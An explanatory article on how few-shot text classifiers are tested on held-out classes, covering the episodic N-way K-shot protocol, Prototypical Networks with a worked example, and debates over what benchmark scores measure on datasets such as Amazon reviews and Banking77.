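# How few-shot text classifiers are evaluated on unseen classes

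## How a classifier is tested on classes it was not trained on

Few-shot text classification means sorting texts into categories with only a handful of labelled examples of each. In its most studied form, the classifier has been trained extensively on other categories but not on these. Researchers evaluate it with a standard test that originated in image recognition in 2016 and spread to text about a year later. The test consists of hundreds or thousands of small, artificial classification problems, called episodes, and the result is the average accuracy across them.

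Such a test is useful when new classes have too few labelled examples to measure accuracy directly. Suppose a bank's software sorts incoming messages into forty request types, and the bank has a large archive of labelled messages for each. The bank then launches a new card and adds three types: card not arrived, card charged twice, and card kept by the machine. Staff find five messages of each type, but fifteen messages are too few to show how well the software will sort the next hundred. If the software learns from all fifteen, none remain to test it on. If staff keep back two of each type, the software learns from only three of each, and the test has six messages, so one mistake changes the score by 17 percentage points.

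The tester can instead use request types that already have plenty of labels. The tester hides some of the forty old types from the classifier during training, then treats them as new, giving the classifier five labelled messages of each and having it sort the rest. Because the rest are already labelled too, the tester can check as many answers as they like and repeat the test with different types and messages. The remaining details are procedural, but they determine much of what the final score means.

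### The procedure

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Few-Shot Text Classification with Distributional Signatures*, set out a version for text that later papers still follow. Write N for the number of classes in an episode, K for the number of labelled examples of each class, and L for the number of further texts per class that the classifier has to label. The test then runs like this:

1. Split the dataset's classes, at random or by theme, into training classes, validation classes (for choosing settings) and held-out classes. No class belongs to two groups.
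2. Train the classifier on labelled texts from the training classes.
3. Draw N of the held-out classes at random.
4. For each of these N classes, draw K texts and show the classifier their labels. Together these N × K texts are the support set. Then draw L other texts of the same class and hide their labels. These N × L texts are the query set.
5. Fit the classifier to the support set, or condition it on the support set.
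6. Have the classifier label every query, and work out the share of correct answers.
7. Discard whatever the classifier took from the support set, return to step 3, and repeat, on text usually 1,000 times. Average the shares.

An episode with N classes and K examples of each is an N-way K-shot episode. Bao and colleagues illustrate a 3-way 1-shot episode with two queries per class, so the classifier gets three labelled texts and has to label six. In *A Neural Few-Shot Text Classification Reality Check*, Dopierre, Gravier and Logerais (2021) used five support texts and five queries per class on intent data, which consists of short messages sorted by what the sender wants. Their 5-way episodes have 25 texts to learn from and 25 to label. The letters vary between papers (Dopierre and colleagues write C for the number of classes), and some authors swap N and K.

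The split in step 1 is the biggest departure from an ordinary test. Ordinarily, a researcher sets aside some texts from every class, so the classifier is tested on new texts from classes it was trained on. Here the researcher sets aside whole classes. The class names need not matter either. Within an episode, a method can use only the numbers 1 to N as labels, and class 1 in one episode may be class 3 in the next. Such a classifier can learn which number goes with which sort of text only from the support set.

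Methods carry out step 5 in different ways. The baseline of Dopierre and colleagues fits an ordinary linear classifier to the support texts, on top of an encoder (the network that turns a text into a vector) whose weights stay frozen during the test. Bao and colleagues use ridge regression, a form of least squares with a penalty on large weights. It has an exact solution, so the program can compute a new classifier for each episode in a single calculation. Other methods fit no parameters and take the support set as an input. In in-context learning, for example, a language model receives the labelled examples in its prompt. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) has such a prompt for Banking77, a collection of about 13,000 customer questions to a bank, grouped under 77 intents. The prompt lists the permitted categories, gives example questions with their categories, and ends with the question to classify.

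The discarding in step 7 matters as much as the fitting. In *Episode-specific Fine-tuning for Metric-based Few-shot Learners with Optimization-based Training*, Zhuang, Peeters and Richard (2025) adjust the weights of their sound classifiers on each support set and stress that they carry no changes over to the next episode. If they did, by the thousandth episode the classifier would already have been fitted to labelled examples of most held-out classes, and those classes would no longer be unseen.

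The arithmetic is simple. For a single episode,

accuracy a = (number of correct answers) / (N × L),

and for m episodes the reported figure is

(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ) / m.

Most teams repeat the whole experiment with several seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) and average the results across seeds, often reporting a confidence interval. Bao and colleagues average 1,000 test episodes for each of five seeds.

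Every class contributes the same number of queries, so a classifier that guesses at random among N classes scores 1/N on average, and one that gives the same answer to every query scores exactly 1/N. This chance level is 20% for five classes, 10% for ten and about 6.7% for fifteen. A few-shot accuracy means little until it is compared with the chance level. One method that Bao and colleagues tested in 2019 scored 28.4% on 5-way 1-shot episodes of Reuters newswire, only 8.4 percentage points above chance.

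### Where the format came from, and why training copied it

The format goes back to *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016). Most of the paper's experiments used images, either handwritten characters from fifty alphabets or photographs from ImageNet. Its Matching Network encodes the query and every support example as vectors, measures how similar the query is to each example, and turns the similarities into weights that add up to one. The probability of a class is the total weight of its support examples. No part of the network is specific to a particular class, so it can take a new support set with new classes without retraining.

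A conventional classifier trained on forty request types learns forty fixed outputs, which are of no use for a forty-first. To handle new classes, a network must learn to use a support set, which it can practise only if its training contains support sets. Vinyals and colleagues state the principle as "test and train conditions must match". Their training loop draws a few training classes, draws a support set and a batch of further examples (the queries) from them, and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct query labels given the support set. It then repeats this with other classes. This is meta-training, and its episodes have the same form as test episodes. *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego, 2026) explains that meta-training differs from testing because the model learns from a loss that includes the query labels, which are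 used only to score the model in the test.

The 2016 paper included one text task. The network was given sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* portion of a standard corpus, each with a word missing, and had to match a new sentence to the one missing the same word. The test words were not used in training. With five candidates, chance accuracy was 20%, and the network reached 32.4%, 36.1% and 38.2% with one, two and three examples of each word. A conventional language model trained on all the words reached 72.8%.

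A year later, Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) simplified the method in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. Their network averages the support vectors of each class and compares the query with the averages. They also found that training episodes should not match the test in every respect. Networks trained on 20-way episodes did better on 5-way tests with photographs than networks trained on 5-way episodes. They guessed that the harder exercise forces the encoder to draw finer distinctions. However, it was usually best to train and test with the same number of shots.

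Researchers later asked whether training needs episodes at all. Laenen and Bertinetto (2020), in *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-Shot Learning*, argued that episodes waste labelled data because they compare queries with support examples but never queries with each other or support examples with each other. For example, a training batch of 20 classes with 5 support and 15 query images each yields 1,500 same-class pairs when used as episodes. Comparing every image with every other yields 3,800 such pairs. The same kind of network scored higher on several image benchmarks when trained on all the pairs. This result covers only methods that compare vectors and do no fitting at test time, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from meta-training in general. But *Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark* (2021) also found that, on average,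 large image models with conventional pretraining beat meta-trained ones on a benchmark made of episodes. Meta-training is therefore an optional way to prepare for the test, and methods trained without episodes can be tested in the same way.

Researchers adopted this whole approach for text early. *User Intent Classification using Memory Networks* (2017) describes Matching Networks as a way to recognise users' intents from limited data. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse Few-Shot Text Classification with Multiple Metrics*, applied few-shot methods to real dialogue intents, a problem very similar to the help desk's. They argued that text tasks differ from one another more than the usual image tasks do, so no single measure of distance suits them all. The results of Bao and colleagues support this, at least for the encoders of 2019. When each text was represented by the average of its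 word vectors, a meta-trained Prototypical Network averaged 40.1% on 5-way 1-shot episodes across six datasets, while a plain nearest-neighbour rule with no meta-training averaged 43.3%. Their explanation was that an edge or a curve helps to recognise almost any object, whereas the words that identify one class of headline are often useless for another.

The test has hardly changed since then, although the encoders have. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Text Classification via Label-guided Distance Scaling*, use the class splits of Bao and colleagues, test on 1,000 episodes and average over five runs. They report 5-way results on news and product reviews, and 10-way and 15-way results on two collections of intents, one of them Banking77. Because the protocol has stayed stable, they could copy the scores of rival methods from earlier papers instead of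 rerunning them. In a September 2026 paper, Galan-Cuenca and colleagues describe episodes from held-out classes as the standard protocol in image recognition too, but argue against relying on it.

### A worked episode

Prototypical Networks are the easiest method to follow by hand, and Gao and colleagues still build on them. Let f(x) be the vector that the encoder produces for text x. The prototype of class k is the mean of its K support vectors:

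cₖ = (1/K) × (sum of f(x) over the K support texts of class k).

For a query x, take the squared Euclidean distance to each prototype, dₖ = ‖f(x) − cₖ‖². The probability of class k is then a softmax over the negative distances:

p(k | x) = exp(−dₖ) / (exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂) + … + exp(−d_N)).

The softmax turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, and the minus sign gives the nearest prototype the largest share. The classifier predicts that prototype's class.

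In this example, the three new request types form a 3-way 2-shot episode. For simplicity, the example uses vectors with two entries, though real encoders produce vectors with hundreds. The encoder maps the query, a new customer message, to (0.5, 0.4).

| Request type | Support vectors | Prototype | Squared distance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card not arrived | (1.0, 0.0) and (0.8, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
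| Card charged twice | (0.0, 1.0) and (0.2, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Card kept by the machine | (−1.0, 0.0) and (−0.8, −0.2) | (−0.9, −0.1) | 2.21 | 0.07 |

The first distance is (0.5 − 0.9)² + (0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, and the others are calculated the same way. The exponentials are 0.779, 0.664 and 0.110, which sum to 1.552. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the last column. The predicted class is "card not arrived", by a small margin over "card charged twice".

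A Matching Network would weigh the six support vectors one by one instead of averaging them in pairs. With the same squared distances it arrives at the same three probabilities here, to two decimals, and with one example per class the two methods coincide exactly. (The original Matching Network used cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the vectors. Snell and colleagues found that Euclidean distance worked better for both.)

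If the customer's card has not arrived, this query counts as one correct answer, and it would count the same if the probability were 0.99 instead of 0.50. If the customer was charged twice, the query counts as zero, although the classifier came close. Unlike the test score, the meta-training loss reflects how close the classifier came. It is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class, so it is 0.69 in the first case and 0.85 in the second. The 0.50 should not be read as a level of confidence, because it depends on the scale of the encoder's vectors. If the encoder doubled the length of every vector, all the squared distances would grow fourfold and the leading probability would rise to 0.65, but the ranking and the accuracy would not change.

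The example also shows how much the result can depend on which texts are drawn for the support set. If a less typical message at (0.6, −0.4) replaces the second "card not arrived" message, the prototype moves to (0.8, −0.2), its squared distance from the query grows to 0.45, and the answer changes to "card charged twice", even though the query and the encoder are the same. This is one reason for averaging over so many episodes, and it is also the problem that Gao and colleagues try to solve. They move each support vector towards a vector for the name of its class, because they think a name lies nearer the middle of the class than a random example does. On 5-way episodes of news headlines with one example per class, the full method scores 67.5%, compared with 57.3% without this step at test time. With five examples per class, the gap shrinks to 3.5 points. Using the name slightly changes what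 "1-shot" means, since the classifier now has one example and a class name, while the networks of 2016 and 2017 had only the example.

### Three tests that share a name

Researchers also use "few-shot" for tests with no held-out classes. Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021) compared six earlier suites for few-shot language tasks when they introduced *FLEX*, a benchmark meant to unify the field's evaluations. Only the suite from Bao and colleagues tested transfer from one set of classes to another in the same dataset. The others tested transfer to a new domain or task, or used a pretrained language model directly. Most of them gave 16 or 32 examples per class, while Bao and colleagues gave one or five, and the number of test episodes ranged from one to 1,000. Readers therefore cannot tell from the words "few-shot accuracy" in an abstract which kind of test was used.

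Text classifiers are tested on unseen classes in three distinct cases, and Banking77 has been used in all of them. Gao and colleagues use it to test a classifier on new classes from the same dataset. They train on 30 of the 77 intents, keep 15 for validation, and draw 10-way and 15-way episodes from the remaining 32. With one example per class, their method scores 85.8% on the 10-way episodes and 81.0% on the 15-way ones.

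*PIVOT* (2026) uses a "5-shot split" of the same data, with all 77 intents as possible answers. The classifier learns from a few examples of each intent and is tested on other messages with those same intents. Five examples of each would make 385 labelled messages. A bank opening a help desk with five examples of every request type and no archive would be in this position. Because the test has no episodes of sampled classes and no unseen class, it measures how well a classifier performs with little labelled data, not how well it handles new classes.

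In a zero-shot test (K = 0 in the notation of episodes), the classifier gets no labelled examples and must work from the names or descriptions of the classes. In *BTZSC*, Aarab (2026) tested 38 models this way on 22 datasets, including Banking77 with all 77 labels. The best model, an 8-billion-parameter model designed for ranking search results, reached an average macro F1 of 0.72. (F1 combines the share of a class's texts that the model finds with the share of its answers for that class that are right, and "macro" means that every class counts equally.) The idea of zero-shot testing is nearly as old as the episode protocol, since Snell and colleagues already had a variant that makes the prototype from a description of the class. The bank would be in this position if it had written one line about each new request type but had not yet found any messages.

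| Test on Banking77 | Possible answers per query | Labelled examples of each | Labelled texts of other Banking77 classes | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes (Gao and colleagues) | 10 or 15, drawn from 32 held-out classes | 1 or 5 | Yes, from 30 training classes | 10% or 6.7% |
| Fixed label set (*PIVOT*) | All 77 | 5 | None, as no other classes exist | 1.3% |
| Zero-shot (Aarab) | All 77 | 0 | None | 1.3% |

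Scores from different rows cannot be compared, because picking one intent out of ten is far easier than picking one out of 77, and only the new-classes test lets the classifier train on other banking questions beforehand. The help desk with forty old request types and three new ones is closest to that test, since it also has an archive of related messages to train on. However, the help desk's next message could belong to any of the 43 types, while an episode built from the new types would give the classifier only three options.

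## Three readings of a few-shot benchmark score

In 2019 Bao and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 81.1% on 5-way 5-shot episodes of Amazon reviews, in which the classifier must identify a product's category from the text of a review. Newer systems do better under the same conditions (Bragg and colleagues reached 90.5% in 2021), but the older figure is still a good test case because Bao and colleagues documented it closely.

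Researchers interpret a few-shot benchmark score in three ways. Some take it as a measure of how well a classifier learns new categories. Others think it mostly measures the encoder, or performance on an artificial task. The dispute was still open in 2026, when Gao and colleagues relied on the test and Galan-Cuenca and colleagues criticised its counterpart for images. The main critics wrote about other datasets, so their arguments need slight adjustment before they apply to product reviews.

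### How the 81.1% came about

The dataset holds 1,000 reviews from each of 24 product categories. Bao and colleagues used ten categories for training, five for validation and nine for testing. They grouped the categories by the words in their reviews, then took the training, validation and test categories from different groups so that the test categories would differ in vocabulary from the training ones.

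The classifier has three parts. Fixed, pretrained word vectors represent each word as a list of numbers. A small network, trained on episodes from the ten training categories, sets each word's weight in the average of a review's word vectors. Ridge regression then fits a new classifier to the 25 labelled reviews of each episode. The small network's input for each word is two statistics rather than the word itself: how rare the word is in the training reviews, and how strongly it points to one of the episode's five categories in the support set.

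### The score as a measure of learning

The people who built the test take a high score to show that a classifier can learn categories it had no labels for before. Vinyals and colleagues specified classes "that have not previously been trained upon", and Bao and colleagues say their test episodes check whether a model can "adapt quickly to new classes".

Part of the case follows from the test's design. Because the numbering of the categories changes from episode to episode, a classifier that ignored the support set would score at chance, 20%, however good its encoder. All 61 points above chance therefore depend on the 25 labelled reviews in the support set, which come from categories that had no labels in training.

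A single success could still be luck, but the average over many episodes estimates a more general quantity,

A = E_C E_S E_q [1 if the classifier labels q correctly, otherwise 0],

where C is a random set of five held-out categories, S is a random support set for them, q is a random query, and E stands for the average over all possible draws. Vinyals and colleagues trained their network to maximise nearly the same quantity, with training classes in place of held-out ones and the logarithm of the correct label's probability in place of the 1 or 0.

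Geng, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *Induction Networks for Few-Shot Text Classification* that the classifier has too many training episodes to memorise, because 159 training classes yield 794,747,031 different sets of five. This argument is weaker for the Amazon reviews, where ten training categories yield only 252 sets of five, though there are far more episodes than that because the reviews vary too.

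But Bao and colleagues have a better argument. They prove that the word weights would not change if every word in an episode were consistently replaced with another word that is equally common in the training reviews. So the small network cannot have stored the fact that "stroller" indicates baby products. It can only carry over a general rule for spotting informative words from the training categories, and that is a good candidate for what "learning to learn" should mean.

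The test also resembles a situation that occurs in practice. Geng and colleagues took one of their datasets from the logs of a dialogue platform where companies define many intents, often with only a few labelled examples of each.

Those who read the score this way still limit how far it applies. Bao and colleagues refer to "new (but related)" classes, and Vinyals and colleagues warn that their network will not work when the test problems differ too much from the training problems.

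### The score as a measure of the encoder

The proof about replaced words covers only the weights. Bao and colleagues note that the word vectors would change with the words, so the accuracy could change too. The vectors may therefore already contain much of the information that separates a stroller review from a guitar review before the test begins. If an encoder already places reviews of the same category close together, the support set is needed for little more than assigning a class number to each cluster. The classifier would still need its 25 labelled reviews to beat 20%, but the learning method would contribute little to its accuracy. Dopierre and colleagues suspect something similar in modern text classifiers, where the pretrained encoder may be what "does most of the learning".

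Dopierre and colleagues mainly object to comparing results from different papers. Every few-shot text classifier combines an encoder with a way of learning from the support set. When researchers published a new learning method, they usually paired it with an encoder that was current at the time. Yu and colleagues, for example, used a different kind of network over word vectors from Geng and colleagues. If the newer system scores higher, nobody can tell whether the learning method or the encoder made the difference. Dopierre and colleagues add that the systems also differ in how they measure distance between vectors, and that researchers often test on only one dataset.

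The same argument had already appeared in image recognition. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, argued that differences in implementation hide how much each method gains. They thought some of the apparent gains came from weak baselines, which earlier authors had trained without standard steps such as adding altered copies of the training images. Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019), in *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*, listed further mismatches. Authors used different versions of the same dataset and networks of different sizes. Some trained on the validation classes, and one team changed its settings between test formats by up to six orders of magnitude. These practices are not necessarily improper, but they make a table of scores from different papers very hard to interpret.

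The complaint applies only partly to the 81.1%. Bao and colleagues gave every method in their main comparison the same pretrained word vectors, so better vectors cannot explain why their method came first. But the score itself might be much higher or lower with other vectors. If a later table lists the 81.1% beside the score of a system with a stronger encoder, the encoder could explain the difference.

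### The score as a measure of an artificial task

Sabo, Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Few-shot Relation Classification*, start from the principle that a test should imitate real use. They study relation classification, in which a program decides how two marked items in a sentence are related, for example that a person works for a company. A user picks a few relations, finds a handful of examples of each, and runs the classifier over ordinary text.

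They argue that in ordinary text some relations are much rarer than others, and that most sentences express none of the user's relations. Many don't express any of the training relations either. They also ask for tests that include pronouns and common nouns as well as names, a condition with no obvious counterpart in product reviews. Tests without these features are easier and, in their view, produce "inflated accuracy numbers".

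The Amazon test is artificial in this way. It has the same number of reviews in every category, and each query belongs to one of five given categories. Suppose a shop wants to find the reviews from five categories in its full stream. Even if all 24 categories were equally common, 79% of the reviews would belong to none of the five. The classifier cannot output "none of these", so it would mislabel all of them. If it kept its 81.1% accuracy on the rest, it would label about 17% of the stream correctly. A program that always output "none of these" would be 79% accurate but useless. For this reason, Sabo and colleagues consider accuracy meaningless on such data and report F1 on the user's relations instead.

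Bragg and colleagues partly agree. They want few-shot tests to include unbalanced support sets and varying numbers of classes, and in their own benchmark each class in a few-shot episode independently gets between one and five examples. But their queries remain balanced, and every query still has a correct answer among the options. Chen and colleagues object instead to taking the test classes from the same dataset as the training classes. They call this unrealistic too, since a user's new classes may come from a different domain.

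### What all sides can accept

These views conflict less than they seem to. Sabo and colleagues keep the N-way K-shot format and define performance as an average over random classes, support sets and queries, as in quantity A above. They object to the pool from which test designers draw queries. Dopierre and colleagues also test on episodes from held-out classes, and object only to crediting the learning method with gains that may come from the encoder.

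That distinction is hard to draw for some methods. In the Prototypical Network of Snell and colleagues, for example, meta-training is meant to produce a better encoder. It is useful there to ask how much of the encoder's quality comes from meta-training and how much from earlier pretraining.

So everyone could accept that the classifier picks the right one of five held-out categories 81.1% of the time on average, given these word vectors, these ten training categories, queries divided equally among the five, and no reviews that fall outside them. They start to disagree when someone drops one of these conditions.

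### The points in dispute

Test classes can share no labels with the training classes and still closely resemble them. If that similarity explains the score, the classifier is reusing what it learned about similar classes, and its accuracy may not hold for less similar ones. In 2016, Vinyals and colleagues trained a network without any dog classes and found that it lost its lead over a conventional network when all the test classes were dogs. Splitting the Amazon categories by vocabulary guards against easy overlap, but every category still consists of Amazon reviews.

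To find out what produces the gains, a researcher has to change the learning method while keeping the encoder, and then do the reverse. Bao and colleagues partly did the first. Ridge regression on the same vectors, with words weighted only by rarity, scored 79.7%, so their learned weights added 1.4 points.

*How do results depend on N and K?* The method scored 81.1% on five classes with five examples each (N = 5, K = 5), but 62.6% with one example each. Dopierre and colleagues expect real applications to have more classes than the usual tests. Dhillon and colleagues complain that researchers tune their methods separately for each combination of N and K, which is impractical for a user whose N and K keep changing. If the ranking of methods also changes with N and K, scoring highest in one setting is weak evidence that a method learns better.

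*How large is the error?* Bao and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.3 points, which measures uncertainty about the average accuracy, not how much accuracy varies between episodes. Dhillon and colleagues stress that this uncertainty shrinks as the number of episodes grows, but the spread between episodes does not. In image recognition, they found the spread so wide that "progress may be illusory". A company with one set of new categories could get an accuracy anywhere within that spread. Extra episodes also add limited information, because nine test categories yield only 126 sets of five, and 1,000 episodes must reuse many of them.

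*How closed is the task?* A defender of the usual test can reply to Sabo and colleagues that it isolates one skill, telling new classes apart, and that a classifier without this skill will also fail in an open setting. That is fair, but it shows only that a good score is necessary for usefulness. How much more a user needs has to be measured, and in Sabo and colleagues' experiments F1 fell from around 80 to around 30 on more realistic data.

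*What did the model already learn in pretraining?* When Vinyals and colleagues started from a pretrained image network, they used one whose training had excluded the test classes. Text researchers can rarely do this. General-purpose word vectors are almost certainly trained on text that mentions strollers and guitars, even if nobody labelled that text by product category. The problem is greater with larger models. In 2021, Bragg and colleagues tested a pretrained language model that scored 88.5% on the Amazon episodes without any training on the ten training categories. They therefore report results with and without meta-training separately. Comparing the two shows what the training classes contribute, but not whether the held-out classes were new to the model.

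## How different the test classes are from the training classes

A class split alone does not control how similar the test classes are to the training classes. If the bank's tester trains the classifier on "card kept by the machine" and holds out "cash kept by the machine", the training data includes labeled examples of nearly the same problem. Holding out every request type that involves a machine removes those examples from training.

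Many papers on text use some of the nine datasets below. Bao and colleagues prepared the first five in this form. The class counts for the four intent datasets come from *ProtAugment* (Dopierre, Gravier and Logerais, 2021), which introduced a training method based on paraphrases. The last column gives the number of different sets of five classes that a test episode can use.

| Dataset | Texts | Examples per class | Training / validation / test classes | Possible 5-way test sets |
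|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | Posts in discussion forums | About 941 | 8 / 5 / 7 | 21 |
| Amazon | Product reviews | 1,000 | 10 / 5 / 9 | 126 |
| Reuters | Newswire articles, 1987 | 20 | 15 / 5 / 11 | 462 |
| HuffPost | News headlines | 900 | 20 / 5 / 16 | 4,368 |
| RCV1 | Newswire articles, 1996–97 | 20 | 37 / 10 / 24 | 42,504 |
| Banking77 | Questions to a bank | About 170 | 25 / 25 / 27 | 80,730 |
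| HWU64 | Requests to a home robot | About 172 | About 23 / 16 / 25 | About 53,130 |
| CLINC150 | Requests to a chatbot | 150 | 50 / 50 / 50 | 2,118,760 |
| Liu | Requests written by crowd workers | 24 to 5,920 | 18 / 18 / 18 | 8,568 |

Some papers use different counts. Gao and colleagues, for example, test on 75 classes of CLINC150 instead of 50, and on 32 classes of Banking77 instead of 27. Two papers can therefore report scores on the same dataset for different sets of test classes.

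### Easy and hard splits

For HuffPost and Reuters, Bao and colleagues made what they call an easy split by shuffling the classes and cutting the list into three parts. For the other datasets, they made a hard split, which keeps related classes together so that the training classes differ greatly from the validation and test classes.

The forums of 20 Newsgroups fall under six broad topics, which made a hard split easy. The classifier trains on the science and recreation forums, the researchers choose its settings using the computer forums, and the test covers politics, religion and items for sale. The Amazon categories have no such hierarchy, so Bao and colleagues grouped them by vocabulary using spectral clustering. This method links similar classes more strongly than dissimilar ones, then cuts the resulting network where the links are weakest. They grouped the RCV1 classes the same way.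 In FewRel, a collection of sentences for relation classification, the test relations are those whose first entity is usually a work of art.

Dopierre and colleagues combined the two ideas for HWU64, whose intents come from 21 domains such as alarms, calendars and cooking. They drew a new random split for each of five runs but always kept all the intents from a domain in the same group. The number of classes in each group therefore changes slightly from run to run, so the counts in the table are marked "about".

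Bao and colleagues gave each dataset only one split, so their results don't show clearly how much the hard split lowers a score. With one example per class, their method scored highest on Reuters (81.8%) and lowest on HuffPost (43.0%), the two datasets with easy splits. Reuters and RCV1 offer the closest comparison between an easy and a hard split, since both consist of newswire articles with 20 examples per class. The method scored 27.7 points lower on RCV1, which has the hard split. But RCV1 also has different topics and articles more than twice as long, so the split may account for only part of the gap.

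### Signs of a gap between training and test classes

Bao and colleagues also measured how much the wording differs between the training and test categories. The nine Amazon test categories contain 34,545 distinct words, and 60.9% of these never occur in the training categories. In Reuters, which was split at random, 47.2% of the 5,249 distinct words in the test categories never occur in the training categories.

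A higher figure for the hard split is expected, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The Amazon test categories hold 9,000 reviews, while the Reuters test classes hold only 220 articles. The percentages also count each distinct word once, however rare. Any two large sets of reviews will differ in thousands of brand names and misspellings, which make up little of the text. A random split of the Amazon categories would have shown how much of the 60.9% comes from the choice of classes.

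Bao and colleagues provide better evidence that the mismatch does harm. In one experiment, they let training adjust the word vectors, which they otherwise kept fixed. Training can change only the vectors of words that occur in the training classes, so the distances between those vectors and the rest become unreliable. On 5-way 5-shot Amazon episodes, a Prototypical Network over averaged word vectors fell from 52.0% to 41.3%, and on Reuters it lost nearly 10 points. Most other methods also got worse, though Bao and colleagues' own method lost only 2.2 points on Amazon and almost nothing on Reuters. The Prototypical Network's loss was about as large on the random split as on the hard split, so ordinary differences between classes seem enough to cause it.

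The learning curves are consistent with this. At intervals during training, Bao and colleagues measured accuracy on 50 episodes of training classes and 50 episodes of unseen classes. On Reuters, a Prototypical Network that processes the words with a convolutional network improves quickly on the training classes, while its accuracy on the unseen classes lags behind. Bao and colleagues' own method fits the training classes more slowly but carries over better to the unseen ones. The Induction Network of Geng and colleagues also overfits the training classes, on both HuffPost and Reuters. These curves help distinguish a classifier that learned little from one that learned things that did not transfer, which is impossible from a low test score alone. Because both datasets have the easy split, the curves show that a gap opens even between randomly chosen classes, but not how much wider it becomes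 when the classes are deliberately dissimilar.

Differences between test and training classes may be a bigger problem for text than for images. In *Boosting Few-Shot Text Classification via Distribution Estimation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that a new image class usually resembles one of the training classes, as an arctic fox resembles a white wolf, whereas a request for the weather has little in common with a request to play music. They tested this with a technique from image recognition that uses statistics from similar training classes to estimate how the examples of a new class vary. Their own version uses the episode's unlabelled queries instead, and a third version uses both. On the news and review datasets with one example per class, the version with both averaged 70.2% and the version with queries alone 72.4%, so adding statistics from the training classes made the results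 slightly worse.

CLINC150 was an exception. With one example per class, the version with both sources scored 98.8%, compared with 98.0% for queries alone. CLINC150's 150 intents come from only ten domains, so a random split will almost always put related intents in both the training and test classes. This fits Liu and colleagues' argument, although a difference of 0.8 points on one dataset is weak evidence for it.

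### Seven categories, however many episodes

A tester can choose five of n test classes in n! / (5! × (n − 5)!) ways, which gives the counts in the table above. With 1,000 episodes, each of the 21 sets from 20 Newsgroups comes up about 48 times, while about four in five of the 4,368 sets from HuffPost never come up.

Even these counts overstate the variety, because the sets overlap. Any two sets of five forums drawn from the seven share at least three, and each forum appears in about 714 of the 1,000 episodes. Because the episodes reuse the same seven forums with different texts, they can measure very precisely how a classifier does on those forums, but not how it would do on any others.

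To put this in symbols, let T be the set of test classes and A_T the average accuracy over every episode that T allows. More episodes bring the reported score closer to A_T. They do not bring A_T closer to the accuracy on new categories in general, because T stays the same. As a rough model, suppose that each category raises or lowers the accuracy by its own amount, and that these amounts have a standard deviation of s points. If the tester picks n test classes at random from a large pool, A_T then has a standard deviation of about

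s / √n.

If s were 10 points, that would be 3.8 points with seven test classes, 2.5 with sixteen and 1.4 with fifty. Running a million episodes instead of 1,000 would not reduce these figures.

A single published split is therefore a weak basis for a general claim such as "method X learns new text classes better than method Y". The split is one draw, and its peculiarities affect every result obtained on it. The test classes in a hard split are not even a random draw. In 20 Newsgroups, three of the seven test forums concern politics, three concern religion and one carries items for sale, so a high score there is good evidence about forums of those kinds.

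### Similar classes in the same episode

A hard split, which keeps related classes together, makes the test harder in two ways. The test classes are far from the training classes, and related classes appear in the same episodes, where the classifier has to tell them apart.

The seven test forums in 20 Newsgroups form 21 pairs, and in six of these both forums share a broad topic. An episode with five classes contains ten pairs, of which at least two, and on average 2.9, share a topic. If the tester drew the five classes from all twenty forums, the average would be only 1.5. A low score on the hard split can therefore mean either that the classifier's training didn't carry over or that forums about religion resemble each other.

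The nearest-neighbour rule that Bao and colleagues tested helps to separate these explanations. It learns nothing from the training classes, so their distance from the test classes cannot affect its scores. With one example per class, it scored lowest on HuffPost (31.4%), followed by 20 Newsgroups (33.9%), RCV1 (43.7%), Amazon (46.7%), FewRel (47.5%) and Reuters (56.5%). Bao and colleagues' full method, which does learn from the training classes, ranks the six datasets in the same order. So the differences between the datasets probably depend more on how distinguishable the test classes are than on how far they lie from the training classes. This also explains how HuffPost can have an easy split and the lowest scores.

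*TART* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from HuffPost in which an earlier method, MLADA, labelled only one of four headlines correctly when the classes were Environment, Science, World News and Tech. When Taste, the food section, replaced Tech, MLADA labelled three of four correctly. Four headlines prove little, but *ContrastNet* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found the same sort of confusion among related HWU64 intents. A Prototypical Network mistook 15% of the requests to turn off the lights for requests to make coffee. Both are commands to a household device, and the domain rule for HWU64 always keeps such intents on the same side of the split.

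A score also depends more on which labelled examples are drawn when the classes are similar. *Predicting the Accuracy of a Few-Shot Classifier* (2020) describes an experiment in which accuracy across random 5-way 5-shot image episodes had a standard deviation of 5.85 points. The choice of classes caused more of this variation than the choice of labelled examples within each class. But the choice of examples mattered much more when the classes were close together, and had no influence when they were far apart.

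### What happens when the split changes

The obvious remedy is to split the classes several times. Dopierre and colleagues chose new training, validation and test classes for each of five runs on the intent datasets. Chen, Zhang and colleagues extended this to the news and review datasets, as did Liu and colleagues. Repeated splits test many more of the classes. For example, five random draws of seven test classes from the twenty forums of 20 Newsgroups cover about 18 forums on average, compared with seven for a single draw.

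Scores vary between such runs. A Prototypical Network averaged 85.6% on 5-way 1-shot intent episodes, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. ContrastNet, which trains the encoder to pull texts of the same class together, had a standard deviation of 2.8 points on news and reviews. But these figures don't isolate the effect of the split, because each run also starts training from a new random seed, which can matter just as much. On the fixed Amazon split of Bao and colleagues, the accuracy of one Prototypical Network varied by 2.7 points between seeds.

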